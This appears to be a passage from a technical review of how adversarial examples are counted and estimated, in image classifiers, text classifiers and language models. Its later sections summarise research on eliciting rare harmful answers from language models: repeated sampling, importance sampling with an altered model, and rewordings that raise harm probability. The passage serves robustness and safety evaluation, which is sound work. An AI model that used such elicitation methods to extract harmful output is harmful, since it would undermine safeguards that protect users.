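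Network U has fewer adversarial inputs than network T within three flips but more within four. The ranking under random noise also reverses as the noise gets stronger. Someone who counted only within five flips would call T more robust, although an attacker can defeat T by changing a single pixel.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that a worst-case robust network always gets the best possible score, a failure probability of zero, because none of the inputs that the noise can produce are adversarial. For networks that do have adversarial inputs, Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest adversarial input may matter more than the density of such inputs when there is a real attacker.

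### Density during robust training

Training might still lower the density of adversarial examples and improve worst-case robustness together. Webb and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST digits. After 100 passes of ordinary training, they trained it for 100 more with Wong and Kolter's method, which minimises a proven upper bound on the worst loss within a permitted change. They raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 0.1 per pixel over the first 50 of these passes. At several points they used multilevel splitting to estimate the density around 50 test images, for changes of up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per pixel.

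Before the network was trained against the worst case within 0.1, it was already robust at that distance around most of the images. At 0.2, the density fell as this training went on. At 0.3, the benefit did not last, and the density began to rise after about 20 passes. Whether the later passes seemed to improve the network would therefore have depended on whether adversarial examples were counted within 0.2 or 0.3.

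### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between random noise and the worst case. The scale is a family of norms with a parameter $q$, which gives more weight to large losses as it grows. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, an image with adversarial density $\rho$ gets the score

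$$\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}^q\right]\right)^{1/q} = \rho^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ the score is the density. As $q$ grows, the score of any image with a positive density approaches 1, so in the limit the score depends only on whether the density is above zero. A density of $10^{-9}$ gives a score of 0.13 at $q = 10$ and 0.81 at $q = 100$.

Changing $q$ can reverse the ranking of two networks by their average score over many images, although it cannot reverse their ranking on a single image, because $\rho^{1/q}$ always rises with $\rho$. Suppose one network has a density of 1 per cent around every image, while another has a density of 50 per cent around one image in 20 and zero around the rest. At $q = 1$, the first network has the lower, and so better, average, 0.01 against 0.025. At $q = 10$ it has the worse one, 0.63 against 0.05, because all of its images have adversarial inputs nearby.

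Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that this norm is hard to compute during training and that $q$ has no clear practical meaning. They set a tolerance $\tau$ instead and try to minimise the share of images whose density exceeds it:

$$\min_f \; \Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y\big] > \tau\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a random change to the image $x$, and $y$ is the correct label. With $\tau = 0.01$, an image counts as a success if the network is right on at least 99 per cent of its altered versions. Robey and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training gives up too much accuracy to remove a few rare errors. They report that, on CIFAR-10 with $\tau = 0.01$, their method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points.

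### Noise and attack side by side

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. The next table shows some of its results for one design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The noise columns give the average chance that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified when uniform noise changes each colour value by up to the stated amount. The last column gives the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest of four attacks.

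| Training method | Accuracy without changes | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| CLP adversarial training | 81.47% | 99.53% | 94.54% | 49.05% |

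PGD training uses adversarial examples found by following the gradient in repeated steps. CLP penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and the altered image. AT-PR is designed to shrink the adversarial volume directly. It runs attacks from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest wholly adversarial region around it. AT-PR took 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD.

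Training on noise cut the density at 0.03 from 2.36 to 0.88 per cent, but the attack still succeeded on every image. PGD training cut the density to 0.37 per cent, and the network still classified nearly half of the images correctly under attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training lowers the density with little or no extra effort, whereas methods aimed at density do not make a network resistant to attack. They suggest that there may be little practical need for such methods. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* also notes that earlier methods like Robey and colleagues' had difficulty maintaining resistance to attack. But adversarial training does not always lower the density, as Ford and colleagues found on MNIST.

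Among the benchmark's seven networks of this design that were trained on adversarial examples, a lower density mostly went with a worse result under attack. AT-PR had the lowest density and the worst result under attack, while CLP had the second-highest density and the best result. However, their densities at 0.03 differ by less than half a percentage point, and the published figures don't include the spread between training runs, so the order could be partly due to chance.

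The noise columns also favour networks with low accuracy, because they leave out every image that the network misclassified before noise was added. They leave out 16 per cent of the test images for PGD training but only 5 per cent for standard training, and the extra images are probably the harder ones. Multiplying the figures in these columns by the network's accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after noise is added. With noise up to 0.03, this share is 92.6 per cent for standard training, 93.3 per cent for training on noise and 83.5 per cent for PGD. With noise up to 0.12, PGD is best at 79.5 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent for training on noise and 44.6 per cent for standard training.

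The same choice affects Robey and colleagues' result. Zhang and colleagues found that the code behind it included images that the network had misclassified from the start. After they corrected this, 92.6 per cent of correctly classified images met the 1 per cent tolerance with Robey and colleagues' method, and 98.0 per cent did with PGD. As shares of all test images, the figures are 83.2 and 82.2 per cent, so the order reverses. Training on random noise does better than both, at 89.4 per cent.

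Attack results can also mislead, because an attack can miss errors. The network trained with Robey and colleagues' method classified 42 per cent of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack but none under two stronger attacks. *Get Global Guarantees* warns that a ranking by attack results may therefore differ from a ranking by true worst-case robustness.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks can also differ by chance, because training starts from random weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then gave a verifier up to five minutes for each of 100 test images to prove that no adversarial input lay within a given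 distance of the image.

At a limit of 0.007, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3 per cent of the images, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 percentage points. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart, although the standard deviation of the networks' accuracies was only 0.057 points. For networks that classified photographs of the Martian surface by whether they showed frost, the standard deviation of the verifier's success rate was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the limit.

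The spread in success rates at a fixed limit exaggerates how much the MNIST networks differed in distance. The average success rate fell from 81.6 per cent at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A difference of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or about 14 per cent, in the distance that the verifier could certify.

Le and Cao compare their spreads with gains of up to 9.85 points reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, and conclude that many of these gains are unconvincing. But their networks had ordinary training, while those papers study ways to improve certified robustness, and such training may vary less between seeds. The Mars result also depends on the choice of limit. The standard deviation was 11.8 points at one limit, which is larger than any of the reported gains, but at most 6.3 at the other five.

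They also checked whether the networks that did best on the first 50 images did best on the other 50. On MNIST the correlation between the two sets was at least 0.97, so the differences came from the networks and not from the choice of images. On the Mars photographs it was as low as 0.31. Sampling error may explain part of this. A success rate of 62 per cent on 50 images has a standard error of up to 7 points, which is more than the spread between the networks at that limit.

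### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two networks fairly, we have to use the same perturbation set for both, preferably at several sizes, because the ranking may change with the size. We should use original images that both networks classify correctly, and report accuracy separately. If a counter runs out of time on some images, we can compare the networks on the images it finished for both, and then calculate how much the missing images could change each average.

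How many training runs we need depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two finished networks can compare those two directly. A claim about a design or a defence requires several networks of each kind. With a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds, the difference between two averages of ten networks each has a standard error of

$$28.9 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{10}} \approx 13 \text{ points},$$

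so even a gap of 20 points could be chance. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error would be 2.7. Baluta and colleagues trained one network per design, so their counts compare four particular networks and cannot show which design tends to have fewer adversarial inputs.

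## Can the adversarial inputs of a language model be counted?

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. There are finitely many sequences of a given length, so the number on which a model fails is well defined once we define failure. The small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) use a list of 48,262 tokens, which allows about $10^{117}$ sequences of 25 tokens. Almost none of these are readable text, so the uniform density of failures, meaning the fraction of all sequences on which the model fails, can be close to zero even if the model fails on all readable English, or 99 per cent even if it handles every sentence that anyone types.

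We therefore have to choose the inputs before we can measure anything. Researchers usually choose a finite set of rewordings of one text for a text classifier, and a probability distribution over prompts for a model that writes text.

### Replacing words with similar words

Suppose a classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and each word may be replaced with a word of similar meaning. If word $i$ has $m_i$ permitted choices, including the original word, the perturbation set of a text with $L$ words contains

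$$m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_L$$

texts. Twenty words with nine choices each give $9^{20}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ versions, far too many to try one by one. If at most two words may change, there are only 12,321 versions, and we can count the errors by trying them all.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight substitutes for each word in reviews from the film site IMDB. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions, and the review with the most had $10^{271}$. One normally trained network classified a review containing "found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

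The substitutes must not change the correct label, which is harder to ensure for words than for pixels. Jia and colleagues took them from a collection of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) in which opposites lie far apart. Repeated substitution could still have changed the label, because a chain of neighbours could lead from "good" to "bad", and 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary were connected in this way. The researchers therefore allowed only one substitution per word, always starting from the original text.

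Jia and colleagues could not try every version of each review, so they bounded the share of reviews that a network classifies correctly in all versions. A search program that combines and mutates promising rewordings gave an upper bound, because it can miss errors. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound. For each word, this method builds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the word's substitutes, then calculates the range of scores that these boxes allow.

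The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word. Suppose a word has two choices, with vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the network adds the two numbers in the vector. Both choices give 1, but sums within the box range from 0 to 2. For twenty such words, the true total is always 20, while the bounds are 0 and 40. Jia and colleagues reduced this error by training the network to keep the bounds tight, which included learning word vectors that fit better into boxes. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews.

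| Training | Correct under the search | Proved correct in all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four random rewordings of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For 742 of the 1,000 reviews, the last network's adversarial count is exactly zero, although a typical review has $10^{31}$ versions. For another 250, the network either misclassifies the original or has at least one adversarial rewording, but the method does not show how many there are, so there could be one or $10^{30}$. The remaining eight reviews are undecided. The proofs for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds. The training that made the network robust also reduced its accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after standard training.

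### Proofs for deeper text classifiers

Interval bounds get looser with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become useless for BERT, a much deeper language model. Researchers therefore turned to smoothed classifiers, which classify many random rewordings of a text and return the most common label. *SAFER* (2020) proves results about such a classifier without using the structure of the underlying network.

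The proof relies on overlap between sets of rewordings. Suppose a word and its replacement share 90 per cent of their random substitutes. If an attacker replaces three words, the old and new texts still share $0.9^3$, or 72.9 per cent, of their random rewordings. The share of rewordings that receive a given label can then change by at most 27.1 percentage points. If 80 per cent of the rewordings were labelled "positive" before the attack, at least 52.9 per cent still are, so the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same. A low density of errors under random substitution can thus prove that no such substitution changes the smoothed classifier's answer, although the network inside it may still have adversarial inputs.

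*Causal Intervention* reports certified accuracy of 76.45 per cent on IMDB and 90.58 per cent on Yelp reviews, about seven points above the next best method on each. It also criticises SAFER for losing accuracy on unaltered text as robustness increased, from 96 to 82 per cent in one comparison.

### Sampling the rewordings

Levy and colleagues estimate the adversarial share of rewordings instead of proving that it is zero. Their method, RoMA, fits a normal curve to a network's confidence scores, and they applied it to language models that classify the sentiment of a sentence. For each sentence, the program picks random positions, replaces the words there with others that have similar vectors, and collects up to 1,000 versions. They also tested spelling errors. Robustness differed between models, between sentiment categories within the same task, and between kinds of change, so a single figure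 for each model would leave out some of these differences.

The check of RoMA against exact counts used small networks, not language models. The choice of substitute words is also a problem. Levy and colleagues use Word2Vec, a standard set of word vectors. Such vectors often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences. If a substitution reverses the meaning of a review, the classifier should change its answer, but the estimate counts the change as a failure.

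### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton study models that write text. They call their problem low probability estimation. Given a model $M$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and a property $C$ that an output either has or lacks, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right]$$

when it is too small for random sampling. This is the density under a stated distribution, except that there is no original input and the output need not be an error.

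They used three transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a model's top-scoring next token is one particular token. They defined eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, and drew each token independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 model runs.

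Two of the methods use importance sampling, which favours inputs that produce the target. The first adjusts the probability of each token separately, so it can fail if the target depends on a combination of tokens, for example if the model produces the target only when the last two tokens are the same. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find such combinations.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, much as RoMA does with confidence. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. If the target requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs,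 then 65,536 inputs contain about 6.6 extreme examples of each. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations then produce the target, which gives an estimate of $10^{-8}$. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent. If they are never extreme together, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is still $10^{-8}$.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

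$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table shows average scores over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
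| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and the random walk was the best method on the largest model. Its score there, 1.48, is what a method would get if every estimate were too high by a factor of eleven, or if every estimate were too low by a factor of 3.8. The normal curve was barely better than a constant guess, which is a reason to be cautious about using such curves for very rare failures.

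Importance sampling cannot be the best method in every case. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate at $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

### A different winner

The ranking also depends on how the methods are scored. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for estimates of zero, which importance sampling often produced, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using a correction fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those probabilities in practice. They repeated the tests with a score that is defined for zeros, and added a version of multilevel splitting that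 moves through activations instead of texts.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. Recombined activations tend to give estimates that are too high, so they did better than splitting when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates.

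Splitting samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. If so, part of the estimated probability belongs to no input. The true values are also uncertain, because a target with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48 per cent. Parulekar and Liu tested nothing larger than the same four-layer model, and they do not present their estimates as safety guarantees.

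### Prompts that fail only sometimes

Deployed language models often pick each token at random, weighted by its score, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. To sort prompts into adversarial and harmless ones, we therefore have to choose how likely a harmful answer must be for a prompt to count as adversarial.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much the cut-off matters. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B answered five of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled tokens instead and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 232 of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the number rose from one to 56.

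An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very accurate judge could inflate these totals. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of safe requests would get at least one flag when sampled 10,000 times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that testing each prompt only a few times can produce an undercount instead. A prompt that fails 5 per cent of the time passes three tests in a row 86 per cent of the time.

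Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They report matching the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. At a probability of $10^{-4}$ this comparison is weak, because 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average and none in 37 per cent of cases. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

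*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need an altered copy of the model. It regularly shifts computation towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and the paper reports better efficiency than plain sampling on small and large models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for such work and describes the field as still at an early stage.

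### Forecasting from a few hundred queries

A developer may test a thousand queries before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what the larger number will bring. They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

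$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.000045, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.0067. The negative logarithms are 10 and 5, so each tenfold increase in queries halves the negative logarithm. The formula then predicts 0.08 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.29 for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries, with one answer each, would probably have shown no failure. If the fitted $k$ is positive, the formula also predicts that, as the number of queries grows, some query will cause the behaviour almost every time, whether or not such a query exists.

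For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which understates the probability of getting any harmful answer.

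The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of using only the highest ten, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The main method was within a factor of ten in 72 per cent of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so relying on a single forecast carries considerable risk. The main method underestimated the true value in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler one.

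They also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ answers shows the behaviour. This chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce it. With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of 0.00003, it is 95 per cent. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast this chance for up to 500,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In all these tests, the small and large sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour after release, or when attackers adapt their queries to the model.

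### Probabilities without a count

The source of the prompts also matters when researchers compare models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts artificially, with a program that draws a short list of random numbers and converts it into a prompt using the word vectors of a second language model. The program then uses a form of multilevel splitting to estimate how often the tested model gives extremely long or repetitive answers. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long answers only.

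The estimates changed substantially when a different second model supplied the word vectors. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as reference values for comparing models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in ordinary use.

Even an exact failure probability would not give the number of harmful prompts. A probability of one in a million could come from a single prompt that makes up a millionth of all traffic, or from a trillion prompts with a probability of $10^{-18}$ each. Harmful prompts that the chosen source never produces do not affect this probability.

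Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment, but each input would then be extremely rare. If all sequences of 25 tokens were equally likely, a failure on one specific prompt would have a probability of $10^{-117}$, whereas the rarest outputs in their experiments had probabilities of about $10^{-9}$.

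## What does a count of billions show about a classifier?

A classifier with billions of adversarial examples seems brittle, meaning that small changes to its inputs easily make it fail. Baluta and colleagues likewise call a network more robust the fewer adversarial examples it has. They expect any trained network to have some, because training is partly random, so they ask whether the number is large enough to be statistically significant.

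A large count is worth taking seriously for several reasons, though each depends on facts about the errors that the count alone doesn't provide. Errors that numerous are unlikely to be isolated accidents, and nobody can correct them one at a time. If they form a connected region, they should survive rounding and faint noise. Dividing the count by the size of the perturbation set also gives the density of errors.

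### How easily a count reaches a billion

Suppose an attack finds one adversarial colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and the network keeps its wrong label when 19 of the 3,072 colour values move up or down by one brightness level, in any combination. Each of the 19 values has three options, so this single image stands for

$$3^{19} = 1{,}162{,}261{,}467$$

adversarial images. They make up about one part in $10^{1457}$ of all images within one level of the one that the attack found.

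Most attacks would produce an image that stays adversarial under any one-level change to 19 of its colour values, even if they weren't designed to. In a linear classifier that gives every colour value a weight of the same size, $w$, moving all 3,072 values by one level in the harmful direction changes the score by $3{,}072\,w$. For the image to stay adversarial, its score only has to be $19\,w$ past the decision boundary, which is 0.6 per cent of that change.

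A count can also reach the billions because the perturbation set is larger. For the least accurate of Baluta and colleagues' networks, NPAQ estimated that 22 per cent of the images with exactly five flipped pixels were adversarial, or 16.8 million. If the share stayed at 22 per cent, the count would be 262 million at six flips and 3.5 billion at seven. There are 16 billion ways to flip seven pixels out of a hundred. A random image from the larger set would be no more likely to cause an error than one with five flips.

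### Many errors from a few faults

Millions of errors can have one simple cause. Imagine a network that misclassifies a 10 by 10 image whenever a change flips at least one of five particular pixels. At exactly five flips, the number of errors is

$$\binom{100}{5} - \binom{95}{5} = 17{,}347{,}001,$$

or 23 per cent of the set, slightly more than NPAQ's estimate for the real network. These errors are clearly not isolated accidents. But the network has only five fragile pixels, and retraining it to rely less on them could remove all 17 million errors together.

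The count is therefore a poor measure of how hard the errors are to remove. It matters more to someone who wants to block known errors with a list. A list of 16.8 million black-and-white images of 100 pixels each would take up about 210 megabytes, which any computer can store, but no list could hold $10^{573}$ images. But even the short list would cover only one original image, and every new digit has its own perturbation set, so a list would fail even if each digit had just one adversarial input.

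Training can correct errors that nobody has listed. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), an overview of research on attacks and defences, a defender can train on the results of an attack and usually wins if the attacker commits to a method first, but defence is extremely difficult when the defender has to commit first and the attacker can adapt. The CIFAR-10 network with certified regions of $10^{573}$ images had already been through adversarial training, which evidently left large regions of error near some images.

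### What an ideal classifier would score

A program that gives every altered image the original's label will also report errors for a perfect classifier, if some of the changes alter the correct answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether a 10 by 10 image has more black pixels than white ones, and the original has 53 black pixels. The right answer is yes as long as at least 51 pixels are black. At exactly five flips, it changes to no if at least four of the flips hit black pixels, which happens in

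$$\binom{53}{4}\cdot 47 + \binom{53}{5} = 16{,}632{,}460$$

images, or 22.1 per cent of the set. A perfect classifier would answer no to all of these, and the program would count every one as adversarial.

The next table compares this classifier with the network that has five fragile pixels and with NPAQ's averages for the real digit network.

| Pixels flipped | Real network (NPAQ) | Five fragile pixels | Perfect classifier |
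|---|---|---|---|
| at most 2 | 11.1% | 9.7% | 0% |
| exactly 3 | 16.5% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| exactly 4 | 17.5% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| exactly 5 | 22.3% | 23.0% | 22.1% |

At five flips, the counts for all three are nearly the same. Only the perfect classifier has no supposed errors within two flips, since two flips cannot change the correct answer for this original. Its share dips at four flips because all four have to hit black pixels to change the answer. At every size, the real network's shares are close to those of the network with five fragile pixels. This does not mean that it has such pixels, because many other faults could produce similar averages over 30 images.

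For digits, we need to know how many flips it takes to turn one digit into another. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair, a 3 and a 7, differed in 63 of 784 pixels, or 8 per cent. An image halfway between them would differ from each by 4 per cent and might have no clear label. Five flips change 5 per cent of a 10 by 10 image, so the five-flip set may contain some ambiguous images, at least around originals that resemble another digit. The comparison is rough, because shrinking the digits and reducing them to black and white alters these distances. But most combinations of five flips do not make an image look more like another digit, so ambiguity probably explains only a small part of the 22 per cent.

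### A task where the true boundary is known

No one knows exactly where the boundary between photographs of cats and photographs of dogs lies, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a task in which a program computes the correct label. Each image shows a curve on a grid of 60 by 60 pixels, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the version called SineNet, a list of 1,200 numbers determines the shape of the curve. The researchers changed these numbers step by step and recomputed the label to estimate how far each curve was from the true boundary. Their search could miss a shorter route, so these distances are upper limits.

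A ResNet-34, a standard image network, was trained on 66 million curves and classified 98.75 per cent of new ones correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. At least 53 per cent of the misclassified curves lay within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6 per cent of all curves, and people also found many of the crossings in the misclassified curves hard to spot.

By contrast, an attack on the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86 per cent with changes averaging only 0.0025 per pixel. The curves the network then misclassified were about as far from the true boundary as curves in general. Few of them were therefore ambiguous, so ambiguity explains at most a small part of the drop in accuracy.

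Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attack to real curves by letting it change the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels. They recomputed the correct label each time, so a changed answer did not count as an error if the correct label had changed to match. The network's accuracy was still 94.8 per cent under the most effective of these attacks. The errors this attack found tended to lie closer to the true boundary than curves in general, though not as close as the network's ordinary mistakes.

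Training on images with added noise, 32 times as large as the attack's change, made the pixel attack much less effective. Accuracy under the attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent. The remaining errors lay about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes, and Kindermans and Staats consider them almost as excusable.

The experiment counted vulnerable images, not the adversarial inputs around each one. Still, it shows why a count needs something to be compared with. A thousand errors around a curve are evidence of a defect if the curve obviously crosses itself, but may be unavoidable if it barely touches itself. The experiment also shows that a defender can correct most errors without listing them, at least on a task with almost unlimited training data. When the images' width and height were doubled, a pixel attack scaled up to match reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to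 88.52 per cent. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the defence to work at every image size, and training on noise has helped much less with photographs.

### Confident labels for static

For photographs, the variety of pictures that people recognise can stand in for the true boundary. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated how many dimensions are spanned by all the inputs to which a network gives one label with more than 90 per cent confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these inputs spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Photographs of one class span only about 10 or 20, depending on the measure. They conclude that there are exponentially many images that the network confidently calls a cat but no person would.

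They also compared 18 networks with different levels of resistance to attack. The more resistant networks had regions with fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained them for this. The most resistant ones still had about 250 dimensions, by the measure that gave 3,060 for the standard network. For a few classes with especially few dimensions, random samples from the region were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Nearly all other samples looked like static.

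The sampling method affects the result. The researchers started from random static and changed it until the network was confident. A standard network becomes confident after hardly any change, so each sample stays close to its original static, and much of the variety among samples comes from the starting points. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because a photograph collection contains only a small part of the images people would accept. People still recognise a cat after faint noise has changed the picture in all 3,072 dimensions.

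Almost any image of static can be changed slightly into one that the network confidently calls a cat. An ideal classifier forced to choose among ten labels would also label static, but it would have no reason to be confident. These images are not adversarial examples under the working definition, because static has no correct label. A network could have an enormous number of them and still make few errors near real photographs. Networks whose regions have fewer dimensions tend to resist attacks better, which suggests that the two problems are related. But this is a correlation, and one network that withstood attacks on 43 per cent of images still had regions of about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions.

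### Which regions survive noise?

If a count covers only images whose pixels have whole-number brightness levels, every adversarial image in it stays adversarial when saved as an ordinary image file, because the file can store it exactly. Whether it also stays adversarial when noise is added depends on how far it lies from the edge of the adversarial region.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested the regions found by PARADE on smoothed classifiers, which here use noisy copies of an image instead of rewordings of a text. They took the middle of each certified box, moved it back within the permitted distance if necessary, and measured how far the smoothed classifier's wrong answer provably extended around it. Around the individual attacks from which PARADE had built the boxes, the wrong answer provably extended on average 16 to 48 per cent as far. The comparison somewhat favours PARADE, because the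 researchers chose the noise level that gave PARADE's images the greatest provable distance and used the same level for the other attacks.

The middle of a wide region is a good place for an adversarial image to survive noise, but a large count does not guarantee that the region is wide in every direction. Suppose PARADE fixes 100 colour values in a box, and noise moves each value up by one level, down by one level or not at all, with equal probability. The chance that none of the 100 values moves is

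$$3^{-100} \approx 2 \times 10^{-48},$$

however many images the box contains. The network may well be wrong outside the box too, but the proof does not cover those images.

### One error is enough for an attacker

Accuracy tests assume that inputs arrive independently. Goodfellow points out that an attacker can break this assumption by searching for a single mistake and sending the same input every time. If one image in a billion is adversarial, a system that receives random images from the set will fail about once in a billion uses, but an attacker who has such an image can make it fail every time. For this attacker, it makes no difference whether the network has one adversarial input or $10^{573}$.

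The number starts to matter when the defender blocks the known image. An attacker with billions of adversarial inputs in the region can then change one pixel and try again, but an attacker with only one has to give up. Density also matters to an attacker who can only guess. At a density of 22 per cent, random guessing finds an error after four or five tries on average, while at one in a billion it takes a billion. An attacker who can follow the network's gradient often finds an error quickly at either density.

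Some attackers also need a particular wrong label. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder trying to get into a secure building by fooling face recognition has to be mistaken for someone with access. The total count includes errors that would not help such an attacker, so a count for each wrong label, like the one from BDD4BNN, is more relevant.

Real attackers also don't have to stay inside the perturbation set. The usual rule allows an attacker to make only small changes to a clean image, which Goodfellow calls a toy game for basic research. He photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading image-recognition system described it only as "material". A small perturbation set around an ordinary photograph of an apple would not include this picture, so a count over that set would miss the error.

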